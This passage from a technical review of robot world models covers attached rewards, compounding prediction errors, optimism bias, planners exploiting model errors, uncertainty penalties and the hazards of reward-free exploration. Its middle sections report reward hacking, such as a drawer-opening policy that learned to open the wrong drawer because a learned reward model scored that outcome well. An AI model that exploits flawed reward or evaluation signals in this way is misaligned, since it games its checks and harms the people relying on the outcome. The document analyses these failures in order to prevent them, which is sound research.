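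A UR5 arm learned to move three balls between two bins. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin and earned 10 for dropping it in the other. It improved slowly for the first two hours, and after eight hours it moved 2.5 balls a minute. The controls prevented some mistakes by letting the arm move up and down only while it held something and by opening the gripper automatically over the correct bin. The other two robots were a second arm, which also learned to pick and place, and a small wheeled robot, which learned to drive to a goal using camera images.

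At two actions a second, the UR5 took 57,600 actions in eight hours. That much physical practice is acceptable with balls and bins, but much less so at a kitchen table with cups and people's hands. A robot that already has a good world model when it receives a task could do most of this practice inside the model.

### Attaching a reward afterwards

Researchers can add a reward to a reward-free world model by labeling some recorded states, for example by marking whether the cup is in the sink, and training a small network to predict the label from the latent state. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) does this for the Atari game Boxing. The world model stays frozen while small networks learn to predict the reward and the end of the game. An actor then trains on rollouts generated by the world model.

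The reward can also be based on the distance to a goal image, as in planning. This needs no labels, but it may penalize useful detours. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that pulling the gripper back to get a better grip can look like a setback because it increases the distance to the goal.

A third option is a separate model that estimates from video how much of the task is complete. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WEVO*, use one to train a humanoid robot's policy inside a video world model. If $p_t$ is the estimated progress at one frame, the reward is the rise in a smoothed version of it:

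$$r_t = \tilde{p}_t - \tilde{p}_{t-1}, \qquad \tilde{p}_t = 0.7\,\tilde{p}_{t-1} + 0.3\,p_t$$

If smoothed progress is 0.40 and the next estimate is 0.50, the reward is 0.03. The smoothing reduces the effect of noise in single frames. Average success on the real robot was 75% with the progress reward and 45% when Chen and colleagues rewarded only the finished task.

### What an attached reward can get wrong

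The actor is trained to maximize its score, so it also learns behavior that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a task where a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained the policy in an ordinary simulator with Robometer, a reward model that scores success from video. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward instead came from the simulator's own record of which drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

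Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each condition. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. That rate rose to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training on true completion.

Their explanation is that training favours any outcome that scores better than the alternatives, even if the right outcome scores better still. In a simplified form, if an outcome had probability $P_0$ before training and earns an average score $R$, then afterwards

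$$P(\text{outcome}) \propto P_0(\text{outcome}) \, e^{R/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how far training may move the policy from where it started. The original policy in simulation succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% and failed in other ways in 68.7%. Take invented scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 for these outcomes, with $\beta = 0.5$. Success then rises to about 35%, but wrong-drawer failures also rise, to 23%, because both replace attempts that achieved little.

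The usual checks can miss a mistake that becomes more common during training. Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, and the success rate rose during training. At the kitchen table, an arm told to bring the empty cup could succeed more often while also picking up the hot tea more often.

Luo and colleagues largely fixed the problem by re-rendering the images of each attempt with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, then scoring those images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. The fix needs no labels, but because the reward ignores changes to other objects, it can't penalise a robot for knocking them over.

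Reward models also struggle when a robot loses progress during an attempt. Liang and colleagues tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots, and none reliably lowered its score when this happened. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked the whole shelf over. Five of nine reward models lowered their scores, and two ended with a higher score than before. None of the 27 could report that the camera couldn't see the relevant part of the scene.

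Liang and colleagues consider policy training the most demanding use of a reward model, because training steers the policy toward the model's errors. The best models are already good enough to choose between finished attempts. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of selection, using imagined outcomes to rank a fixed set of candidate actions and to choose real attempts for the policy to copy.

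### Pretraining on many robots, then learning one task

*Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Scannell and colleagues, 2025) tested how much reward-free pretraining reduces the experience needed for a task. The tests covered 72 simulated tasks (50 manipulation and 22 locomotion) and six kinds of robot body. Many of the recordings used for pretraining showed poor attempts.

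The world model is Dreamer's, without the reward terms and enlarged to 280 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues filled the shorter action lists with zeros so that one model could control bodies with different numbers of joints. The robot then practised one task with rewards, while a reward predictor learned from this new experience and an actor and critic trained on trajectories predicted by the world model.

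After 150,000 steps on a task, the pretrained agents scored about 35% higher than DreamerV3 and DrQ-v2, which both learned from scratch. Their scores roughly matched what the other two reached after 500,000 steps on the locomotion tasks and a million on the manipulation tasks. That is 70–85% fewer steps in which something could go wrong, though 150,000 steps would still take a robot about two hours at 20 actions a second.

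Pretraining the world model alone was often not enough, particularly for tasks whose rewards are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues explain that a robot new to a task sees only a narrow range of situations, so all its imagined rollouts begin there and may never reach the goal. The reward predictor also learns only from this range. If the pretrained model generates a rollout of the arm lifting a cup, a reward predictor trained without examples of lifted cups may score it wrongly, and the actor will learn nothing from a good rollout. Continued training on the narrow data can also make the world model forget what it learned before.

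To address this, they searched the old recordings for situations similar to the new task, used these as extra starting points for imagined rollouts, and guided the robot to collect data closer to the recorded behaviour. For a real robot, this guidance might also be safer than random exploration if the recorded behaviour is safe. This dataset includes poor attempts, so its behaviour is not guaranteed to be safe.

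### Learning the task from demonstrations

If an expert can demonstrate the task, the robot may not need a separate reward model at all. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, introduced IQ-MPC, which derives a reward from the critic. Their critic, $Q(z, a)$, estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in latent state $z$. Subtracting the value of the next state, $V(z')$, leaves the reward for that one step:

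$$r(z, a) = Q(z, a) - \gamma V(z')$$

If $Q$ is 5, $V$ is 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the step's reward is 1.4. Training adjusts the critic so that the expert's actions earn high rewards by this formula. A planner then uses these rewards to choose actions in the world model, and a learned policy provides the starting point for its search. Li and colleagues report that the method reached expert-level performance on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, and that the derived rewards correlated with the true ones.

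The demonstrations still define the task, even though nobody supplies a score. The critic's loss also helps train the encoder, so the latent state may favour information that matters for that task, as it can with a reward. The robot must also gather its own experience during training, and imitation doesn't make its early attempts safe.

### Transfer to tasks the model has never seen

*What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well world-action models transfer to new tasks. These models predict how a scene should develop and use that prediction to choose actions.

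In one system, a video generator took a starting image and an instruction and produced a video of the task being done. A separate model, trained on 9,637 hours of robot data, worked out which movements would produce each change between frames, and a simulated robot carried them out. The generator had not been trained on any of the test tasks.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the robot succeeded in 57% of trials when the second model worked from real recordings of the new tasks, but in at most 0.4% when it worked from generated videos. Even with 50 attempts at each task, at least one succeeded only about 5% of the time. The generated videos often looked plausible, but the gripper was flat or its fingers were in impossible positions, while the generator had used its capacity on the background.

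Zhao, Ye and colleagues then penalised the generator when the movements recovered from its video differed from the real ones. Success on the new tasks rose to 47.0% with one generator and 51.7% with another. This large improvement required no task reward, and it suggests that much of the failure came from what the generators had been trained to get right. The penalty depends on a good action-recovery model, however. When they added it to a complete world-action model, it helped only if the action-recovery model had trained on more than roughly 3,500–5,000 hours of data, and it made results worse with less.

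### Learned models or rebuilt simulators

A policy can also practise in a conventional physics simulator. In November 2026, Vedder predicted in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that the winning approach would be to rebuild real scenes in traditional simulators, train policies there and then use them in the real world. He argues that robots trained by imitation are too unreliable and that people can't correct them by hand for every new task. Language models had similar problems, which he says reinforcement learning greatly reduced.

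World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) gives the most direct evidence for this approach, although it is a company's account of its own product. World Labs rebuilds a real task as a simulation and checks it by running the same movements in both. Policies trained only in these simulations ran on real robots for an hour without help in each of five tasks, including plugging in cables and moving test tubes. In another task, policies ranked in the same order over 2,000 simulated trials each as they did over 100 real ones.

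Such a simulator is useful for safety because it records exact positions, contacts and forces. These show whether a cup fell or how hard the gripper pressed on a hand, while a video world model needs another network to estimate this from generated images.

Engineers can't write good equations for everything a robot touches. Lee (2026) notes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that simulated practice worked well for teaching a robot to walk but works less well for many other tasks. *learned sims* argues that simulators will eventually have to learn from data how things like an egg cracking into a hot pan or a paintbrush dragging across a wall behave.

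Some researchers already use learned models for this reason. In Paxton (2026), *Ep#101*, Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambakht present a method that combines a large world model, which generates accurate rollouts, with a small one that needs little compute to work out how the policy should change. Policies trained this way pushed and grasped objects on real robots without further training. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) also learns a model of a soft robot from recorded data, then trains a policy on its rollouts. But World Labs' results include flexible cables, so a rebuilt simulator can sometimes handle soft materials too.

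Chen and colleagues compared the approaches on the same humanoid robot, a Unitree G1. They rebuilt each scene in a realistic simulator, generated demonstrations there and trained a starting policy. They then tried several ways of improving the policy, using the same learning algorithm each time. The table shows success rates over 20 real trials per task.

| Where the policy improved | Bottle into box | Bottle to floor basket | Lift and move basket | Mean |
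|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40% | 20% | 10% | 23.3% |
| Rebuilt simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 20 recorded real attempts per task | 60% | 45% | 40% | 48.3% |
| Video world model | 85% | 75% | 65% | 75.0% |

Further training in the simulator made the robot worse at every task. The world model learned from the same 20 real attempts per task as in the third row, and generated 480 imagined practice episodes from them. The results therefore compare practice in the world model with learning from a few recordings, and a robot that kept practising in the real world might do better. Each result comes from a single training run.

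These results favour the learned model, but they don't show that it handles contact better. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited differences between the simulator's images and the real camera's. The simulator's physics helped the world model, which first trained on 11 hours of simulated play, including slips, missed grasps and collisions. Without the play data, mean success fell from 75.0% to 63.3%. Chen and colleagues simulated the play because they considered unrestricted play unsafe on the real robot.

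*XMimic and XSoma* (2026) also combines the two. It trains a world model on data from 4,096 parallel simulations, then trains a humanoid's policy inside that world model. Such combinations let a simulator supply the dangerous experience, but a robot may still need a lot of practice in the real world. Chen and colleagues kept 10 successful and 10 failed attempts for each task and discarded the extra failures. Their starting policy lifted the basket in 10% of attempts, so collecting 10 successes would take about 100 real attempts, around 90 of them failures.

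## Where predictions fail and how planners exploit the errors

Planning and imagined practice both go wrong when the world model's predictions are wrong. Predictions fail for four main reasons: small errors grow over a long rollout, the robot meets a situation unlike its training data, the latent state leaves out a hazard, or the data contain so few accidents that the model predicts success where the robot would fail. The usual remedy, a penalty on the model's uncertainty, helps with growing errors and unfamiliar situations but does little about hazards missing from the latent state or accidents missing from the data.

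### Errors that grow over a rollout

Each step of an imagined rollout starts from the previous prediction, so it inherits that prediction's error and adds a new one. Suppose every step adds an error $e$ and multiplies the inherited error by $L$. After $T$ steps the total error is

$$E_T = e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1})$$

With $e = 1$ mm, the result depends almost entirely on $L$:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
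|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 8 | 6 mm | 8 mm | 11 mm |
| 32 | 10 mm | 32 mm | 20 cm |
| 100 | 10 mm | 10 cm | 138 m |

The last figure just means the prediction has become worthless. Friction tends to make $L$ small, because a cup sliding slightly too fast soon stops anyway. A cup teetering on its rim has a large $L$, because a tiny difference decides whether it falls. All three columns have the same one-step error, so a test of one-step accuracy can't distinguish them. Lu and colleagues also argue that, for robots in general, accurate short-term prediction doesn't guarantee good behaviour over a long task.

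Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, measured how prediction error grew during rollouts for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their model receives 32 steps of recorded motion, at 50 steps a second, and then continues from its own predictions. The disagreement among its five output networks grew along with the error, which makes a penalty on disagreement useful here.

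### Situations unlike the training data

Errors also concentrate where data are scarce. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks. They studied rollouts that look smooth and plausible but diverge from the simulator. In Pong, for example, the ball could jump back into play after a player had scored.

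Some of these errors arise before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder put the agent and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from the training data. On ten tasks outside the training data, the squared error of the reconstructed images was roughly 120 times as large as on familiar tasks. A kitchen robot with this problem might represent a wine glass as the most similar mug it had seen and plan a grip suited to the mug.

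Fifty recordings of each new task nearly closed the gap. Ready-made image encoders trained on far more data had almost no gap to begin with, which is encouraging for models such as V-JEPA 2-AC that use a large frozen encoder. However, the predictors in these models learn from a much smaller set of robot recordings and can still fail.

Hansen and Wang could also tell where the model would go wrong by using three measures of its instability, one of which was how much its predictions varied when it started from different random noise. Each measure's correlation with the actual quality of the rollout had a magnitude of about 0.80. All of this was in simulation, and they leave open whether it holds for real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view.

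### Hazards missing from the latent state

More data of the same kind won't help if the encoder discards the hazard. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the latent state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. By the time the obstacle comes into view, the robot may be too close to stop.

Measures of epistemic uncertainty can miss this failure. Suppose one in twenty cups in the recordings was full, and full and empty cups have the same latent state. With enough data, every model in an ensemble learns that tilting a cup causes a spill 5% of the time, so their disagreement is close to zero. But for the full cup in the gripper, the real chance of a spill is close to 100%. The robot would need another measurement, such as one from the touch sensor in the rice-pouring experiment described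 earlier.

### Too few accidents in the data

*MiraBench* tests whether robot world models follow the actions they receive. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call predicting success when an action should fail "optimism bias". To test for it, they altered successful movements in six ways, such as loosening the grip, letting go too early or tilting the wrist, and checked whether the predicted video still showed the task succeeding. The bias was widespread across 12 model configurations, and larger models didn't reliably follow actions better than smaller ones.

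In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a world model's predictions of failure on a real robot. They recorded a Franka arm moving a cup, altered the successful command sequences, and ran the altered versions on the arm to confirm that they failed. They had adapted the world model to the scene using only successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 confirmed failures, the model's prediction was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

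"Closer" here refers to the distance between encoded images, which is a harsher measure than human judgment. In a smaller test with 15 failures, 13 predictions counted as successes by this measure, compared with 8 by majority vote of three human raters. But a safety check that missed 8 of 15 failures would still be of little use.

Xu and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain the bias. Suppose the data contain only one action for each situation $x$, so that $a = \pi(x)$. Then for any predictor $f(x, a)$, the predictor $h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ ignores the action and fits the data equally well. If the operators always gripped the cup firmly, a model can fit their recordings without learning what a loose grip does.

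World models are weakest at predicting how a handled object, such as a cup, will move. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) shifted or mistimed simulated grasps so that the gripper pushed, tilted or dropped the object. They compared five pretrained models with a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The best model's error in the object's position was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. One model, Cosmos3 Nano, had an error 38% below the baseline for the gripper but only 3% below it for the object.

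Training on failures helps a good deal. Xu and colleagues added 90 failed and 24 successful runs of altered commands to the training data, and the number of new failures for which the model predicted something like success fell from 27 in 30 to 10 in 30. Zhao and colleagues trained on simulated failures, with extra training terms that emphasise the regions where objects make contact, and cut Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 28%. The gain carried over slightly to video of real failures, but the same training increased the object error of one of the three models they tried.

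Real data without failures can even make a policy worse. Li and colleagues trained policies for the real ANYmal D from a million recorded steps, replacing more and more of the simulated steps with real ones:

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

Some real data helped because the simulator isn't perfect, but with more of it, performance fell and failures became more common. The researchers attribute this to the lack of risky behaviour in the real recordings. The counterfactual test in *OpenWAM* pointed to the same problem with recordings of careful behaviour.

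### Why searching for the best plan makes it worse

A planner that scores many plans and picks the highest-scoring one tends to pick a plan whose score is too high, even when random errors are equally likely to raise or lower each score. If $N$ plans are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the chosen plan's score is too high by an average of about $1.5s$ for 10 plans, $2.5s$ for 100, $3.2s$ for 1,000 and $3.9s$ for 10,000.

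Suppose the arm has to reach past the cup. A thousand candidate plans would all move the gripper past it at a distance of 2 cm, and the model estimates each clearance with a random error of 1 cm. The plan that looks safest has a predicted clearance of about 5.2 cm, but its actual clearance is 2 cm, the same as the others.

A rule that rejects plans with less than 4 cm of predicted clearance works well for a single plan, because an error of 2 cm or more in the wrong direction has a probability of only 2.3%. But when the planner searches a thousand plans, about 23 will pass because of errors that large, and the search will almost always find one.

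The effect is stronger when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose 500 plans go through a familiar part of the table, with a true clearance of 6 cm and typical errors of 0.3 cm. Another 500 go through an unfamiliar part, with a true clearance of 2 cm and typical errors of 2 cm. On average, the best familiar plan appears to clear the cup by 6.9 cm and the best unfamiliar one by 8.1 cm. The planner therefore picks the unfamiliar route, which is more dangerous and less well understood.

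Similar plans share much of their error, so a thousand of them give fewer than a thousand independent chances for an error to make a bad plan score well. But planners also steer their search towards high scores. The cross-entropy method draws its next samples around the plans that scored best, and gradient descent adjusts a plan in whatever direction raises its score, even where the model is wrong. If the model is biased towards success, bad plans can score well without any chance error. For example, if it predicts that a cup will stay put when the gripper hits it, every path through the cup looks harmless.

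### Penalising uncertainty

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced a well-known version, MOPO, in 2020 for learning from fixed recordings:

$$\tilde{r}(z, a) = \hat{r}(z, a) - \lambda\, u(z, a)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, then the penalised total in imagination is a lower bound on the real one:

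$$J_r(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde{r}(z_t, a_t)\Big]$$

A policy must then perform at least as well in reality as its penalised score. In the example with the two parts of the table, subtracting two standard deviations leaves the familiar plan with 6.3 cm and the unfamiliar one with 4.1 cm, so the planner chooses the familiar, safer plan.

Li and colleagues applied this method to physical robots. Their model has a shared recurrent network that summarises the recent past and five small output networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next observation. The variance among the five means serves as $u$, while the variances that the networks predict represent chance. The model trains without a reward. A hand-written formula then turns its predictions of speed, joint torque and contact into a reward for walking, and a policy trains on imagined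 rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

The resulting policies controlled two real robots, ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the policy earned high rewards in imagination, but the real robots walked unsteadily and often collided with things. With $\lambda = 2.0$, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements. With $\lambda = 1.0$, they walked stably. The best ANYmal policy scored 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the policy that had collected the real data and 0.88 for one trained by trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator.

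This is good evidence that the penalty reduces exploitation on real hardware, but it comes from walking robots that read their own joints, not from an arm that has to find a cup in a camera image. The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the reward and of the uncertainty, so 1.0 won't necessarily suit another robot. Tuning $\lambda$ on the real machine would mean trying some values that are too low, which would cause collisions.

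*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), as its title indicates, cuts imagined rollouts short instead of penalising them. In *Long-horizon Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, Ni, Derman, Jain and colleagues (2025) question whether penalties and short rollouts are always necessary. They keep a range of plausible world models and train an agent to earn the most reward on average across them, adapting as it observes more. This may well improve task performance when the data are poor, but it is less attractive for a cup near the edge, since averaging can favour a push that knocks the cup to the floor in two of five models. Pessimism is easier to justify when the harm is irreversible, and designers can apply it to estimates of safety cost as well as to rewards.

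### Seeking uncertainty and distrusting it

Plan2Explore rewards the robot for disagreement among its models, while a disagreement penalty reduces the reward. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use both in one agent in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*. They estimate the "knowledge boundary", the limit of the region where the world model's predictions are reliable, from the disagreement $u$ among five small predictors attached to DreamerV3.

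Disagreement first serves as an intrinsic reward, which they add to the task reward with a fixed weight. It then serves as a filter on imagined rollouts. For each imagined step $t$, the agent keeps a running mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the disagreement at that depth. It flags a state if

$$u_t > m_t + 2\sigma_t$$

and discards the whole rollout if at least a quarter of its states have flags. In a 16-step rollout, four flagged states are enough. The threshold varies with depth because disagreement normally rises along a rollout, and a single threshold for all steps would throw away long but reasonable rollouts. It gave worse results when they tried it.

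In a driving simulator, the agent travelled 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, but the intensity of its crashes was 25% higher. If that figure is a total for each episode, crash intensity per metre was about the same. This makes sense because the filter only decides which imagined experience the policy learns from. It keeps false predictions out of training but doesn't stop the intrinsic reward from leading the car into danger.

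The threshold is also relative to other recent rollouts, so if the model is bad everywhere, $m_t$ is high and the agent flags few states. The filter catches unusually uncertain rollouts, which are not necessarily the inaccurate ones.

### When the models are wrong together

Disagreement is a stand-in for error, and it captures only part of it. If $y$ is what really happens and $\mu_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, with average $\bar{\mu}$, then

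$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - y)^2 \;=\; (\bar{\mu} - y)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2$$

The last term is the spread among the models, which the robot can calculate. The term before it is the error they share, and the robot can't calculate that without knowing $y$.

Suppose five models predict that a badly timed grasp will move the cup by 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 cm, but the gripper knocks it 9 cm. The average prediction is 0.1 cm, so the models' shared error contributes about 79 cm² to their mean squared error, while the spread between them contributes only 0.004 cm². A penalty based on disagreement would treat this as one of the models' safest predictions.

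Models in an ensemble are likely to make the same errors when those errors have a common cause. Random starting weights make networks differ where data are missing, but not in what the data fail to distinguish. Five models trained on the same successful demonstrations may all learn to ignore the action, as the proof by Xu and colleagues allows, and then predict the same false success. Xu and colleagues did not test an ensemble, so how often this happens is unknown. Models that share an encoder also lack the same information if the encoder leaves it out. The five output networks of Li and colleagues share a recurrent network too, which saves computation but is another possible source of shared errors.

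The lower bound behind MOPO depends on $u$ never being smaller than the true error. An ensemble that assigns low uncertainty to a wrong prediction breaks this condition, and the policy receives no signal of the error.

### Checking calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. Of all the movements for which it predicts a 10% chance of a spill, about 10% should end in one. For a quantity such as the cup's position, the model's 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Checking this requires recordings that the model hasn't trained on.

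Hansen and Wang report a correlation between uncertainty and error, which is a weaker property. If a model's error estimates were all ten times too small, they would still rank situations perfectly by error. That ranking is enough to decide where to explore next, but setting a safety margin requires the actual size of the error. If the estimates are too small by a constant factor, engineers can measure that factor on held-out data and multiply the estimates by it.

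That correction is only as good as the held-out data. Suppose the cup fell in 10 of 1,000 recorded pushes, and a model's 90% intervals contain the outcomes of 900 ordinary pushes but none of the falls. The model has exactly 90% coverage and passes the test despite missing every fall, so accidents need a separate check.

A model can also pass a test on accidents by predicting failure for everything. On one set of long simulated tasks, the repaired model of Xu and colleagues rated only 2.5% of failed attempts as likely successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successful attempts as failures. They therefore recommend reporting how well a model separates successes from failures. One measure is the probability that it gives a random success a better score than a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. On the real arm with the cup, this probability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 after the model had trained on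 failures.

The model also has to be calibrated for the plans that the robot carries out. In the example with a thousand plans, the model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, and the true clearance is within about 2 cm of the prediction for 95% of the plans. But the prediction is almost never that accurate for the plan that the search selects. Testing the model on randomly chosen movements would miss this problem, but comparing predictions with outcomes for the plans that the planner chooses would reveal it. Some safety filters make this comparison continuously while the robot runs and widen their margins when the errors grow.

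Testing a model on accidents requires examples of them. Zhao and colleagues produced most of theirs in a simulator, where dropping an object does no damage, and kept 300 real failures for evaluation. Xu and colleagues gave a real arm commands that they expected to fail. That is reasonable with a cup on a laboratory table, but nobody could test a model's predictions about harm to a person's fingers this way.

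## What a robot can damage while exploring, and the limits set outside the model

A robot that collects its own data will make many movements whose results its model can't yet predict. Some of these movements will wear out the arm, break a cup, hurt somebody or leave the robot stuck. Most protection today comes from outside the world model. Researchers set up experiments so that mistakes do little harm, and engineers build limits into the machine.

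### Worn gears, broken cups and trapped fingers

Exploration is hard on motors and gears because the robot changes direction so often, and every reversal jolts the gears. Suppose an arm receives 20 commands a second, and each one moves it left or right at random. It reverses on half of its steps, or about 36,000 times an hour. An arm that sweeps smoothly from side to side, taking two seconds each way, reverses 1,800 times an hour. Larger movements also cause larger jolts. Raw prediction error favours larger movements, which is one reason to avoid using it as a reward on a real arm.

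Moving gently does little to protect a cup near the edge of a table. A 300-gram cup that falls from a height of 75 cm lands at nearly 4 metres per second, however softly the arm nudged it. The cup gains about 2.2 joules of energy from the fall, compared with less than a thousandth of a joule from a push at 5 cm per second.

A robot can injure people by hitting or trapping them. Slowing down makes impacts much less harmful, because their energy grows with the square of the speed. If the moving part of an arm acts like a 5 kg mass, it carries 2.5 joules at one metre per second and only 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. Slowing down helps less when the arm traps a hand against the table, because the motors can keep pushing. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow trapped and broke a seven-year-old boy's finger after he reached for the board too soon. The robot was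 making ordinary chess moves, which are much more regular than the movements of an arm exploring for unexpected results.

Whether a robot can recover from a mistake depends partly on its skills. The robot dog in the *DayDreamer* experiments could recover from lying on its back once it had learned to roll over. An arm can learn to drag a block out of a corner, but a person may have to pick up a ball from the floor, and no skill the robot learns will repair a broken cup.

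### Does removing the reward make exploration safer?

One exploration phase can serve many tasks, so the robot may have fewer accidents in total. Suppose free exploration takes $T_0$ hours and causes $h_0$ accidents an hour. Learning one task from scratch takes $T_1$ hours at a rate of $h_1$, and learning it with the finished world model takes $T_2$ hours at a rate of $h_2$. Exploring first causes fewer accidents if the number of tasks $N$ is large enough:

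$$N > \frac{T_0 h_0}{T_1 h_1 - T_2 h_2}$$

In an invented example, a robot explores for 100 hours and has an accident every 10 hours, for a total of 10 accidents. Each task then takes 10 hours to learn from scratch or 2 hours with the model, with an accident every 20 hours either way. Using the model therefore avoids 0.4 accidents per task, so it takes 25 tasks to offset the 10 accidents from exploration.

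The real number could be very different. In the Craftax experiments by Keller and colleagues, exploration would have saved as many steps as it used by about the second task. In the worst-case bounds of Jin and colleagues, reward-free exploration takes as many episodes as learning $S$ separate tasks, where $S$ is the number of states. Both comparisons count steps or episodes, not accidents, so they overstate the benefit of exploration if an exploratory step is more dangerous than an ordinary one.

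Training on recordings avoids damage from exploration because the robot adds no trials of its own, and a good model lets it rehearse risky movements without performing them. Removing the task reward also removes one incentive to take risks. For example, an arm that earns points for each cup it puts in the sink can score more by rushing past someone's wrist.

A robot that explores without a task has no reason to avoid places that no task needs. In *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simulated four-legged robot could learn to reach one corner of a square room. An agent that explored without a task reward covered the whole room about evenly and spent much of its time far from that corner, which they call over-exploration. This only wastes time in an empty room, but in a kitchen it could lead a robot to the hotplate or the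 edge of the table.

Curiosity draws the robot towards whatever it can disturb. When Zarifis and colleagues added the world model's prediction error to the reward, objects moved more than 5 cm about 18% more often. In an example run, that part of the reward tended to rise while an object was moving. The researchers wanted the robot to move objects, and a robot can't learn how objects respond to touch if it never touches them. But the reward doesn't distinguish between sliding a cup across the table and pushing it off the edge.

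Task rewards often contain some information about harm, even when nobody designed them for safety. For example, the robot dog's reward for being upright also discouraged falls. Without such rewards, a fall is just another outcome to learn about.

A curious robot has an indirect reason to protect itself, because a broken robot collects no more intrinsic reward. Suppose ordinary exploration earns 1 point a step and the discount factor is 0.99, so that future reward is worth about 100 points. A fall that earns 50 points for novelty but ends the exploration leaves the robot about 50 points worse off. If a person puts the robot back on its feet within seconds, however, it keeps the 50 points and loses almost nothing, so quick resets can teach it that falling has little downside. Breaking a cup or injuring a person's hand doesn't stop the robot from exploring, so this incentive doesn't discourage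 either one.

The arguments for lower risk are mostly that the robot has to explore less. For a robot that gathers its own data, the arguments for higher risk seem more serious because they concern what it does while exploring, and a single bad movement can cause an injury that outweighs any hours saved. Telling the robot what counts as harm would address this while keeping a model that serves many tasks, but neither prediction error nor curiosity can provide that definition.

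### Where a definition of harm can come from

The simplest source of a limit is a written rule, such as "keep the gripper below 25 cm per second when a hand is within half a metre". It works from the start, without the robot having to learn from accidents. But it covers only the dangers somebody thought of, and the robot must be able to measure the quantities in it.

Some kinds of harm are easier to recognise than to define. A person can mark the moments in old recordings when something spilled, and a network can learn to predict those labels from the latent state. Its predictions extend to new cups and new spills as long as the latent state distinguishes them. Training requires recorded failures, which are easy to collect for dropped blocks, but it would be unacceptable to let a robot crush people's fingers to collect them.

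A person watching can notice trouble that nobody foresaw and stop the robot, but people are slow to react. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 cm in the half second a person might take. Supervision is also expensive, and robot play is attractive partly because it can continue overnight with nobody there.

Engineers can also supply a safe baseline policy, which gives the robot a way to avoid harm without a definition of harm. An arm with an empty gripper may only need to stand still, but the arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate had to lift the pan. The baseline doesn't show which other behaviour would be safe, so the robot has to find that out some other way if it is to learn anything new.

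### How researchers have contained real robots

Researchers have mostly made sure that a bad movement could do little damage. The real-robot studies in earlier sections restricted how the robot could move and mostly used objects that survive a fall, such as balls, blocks and towels. Some also had a person present to move the robot when it strayed.

These arrangements take work to set up. Yang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Nagabandi and others in which a robot hand learned to rotate balls. The researchers placed a funnel under the hand to catch dropped balls, added a second robot arm to pick them up, and wrote a script for putting them back.

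All of these limits reflect human judgements about harm. People added a funnel because they considered a ball on the floor a nuisance, and they decided which movements were too drastic to allow. A robot that learns without a reward can therefore still depend on people's knowledge of what to avoid. The results also come from places that people had already made fairly safe, so they give little idea of how many accidents the same methods would cause in an ordinary kitchen.

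### Learning without resets

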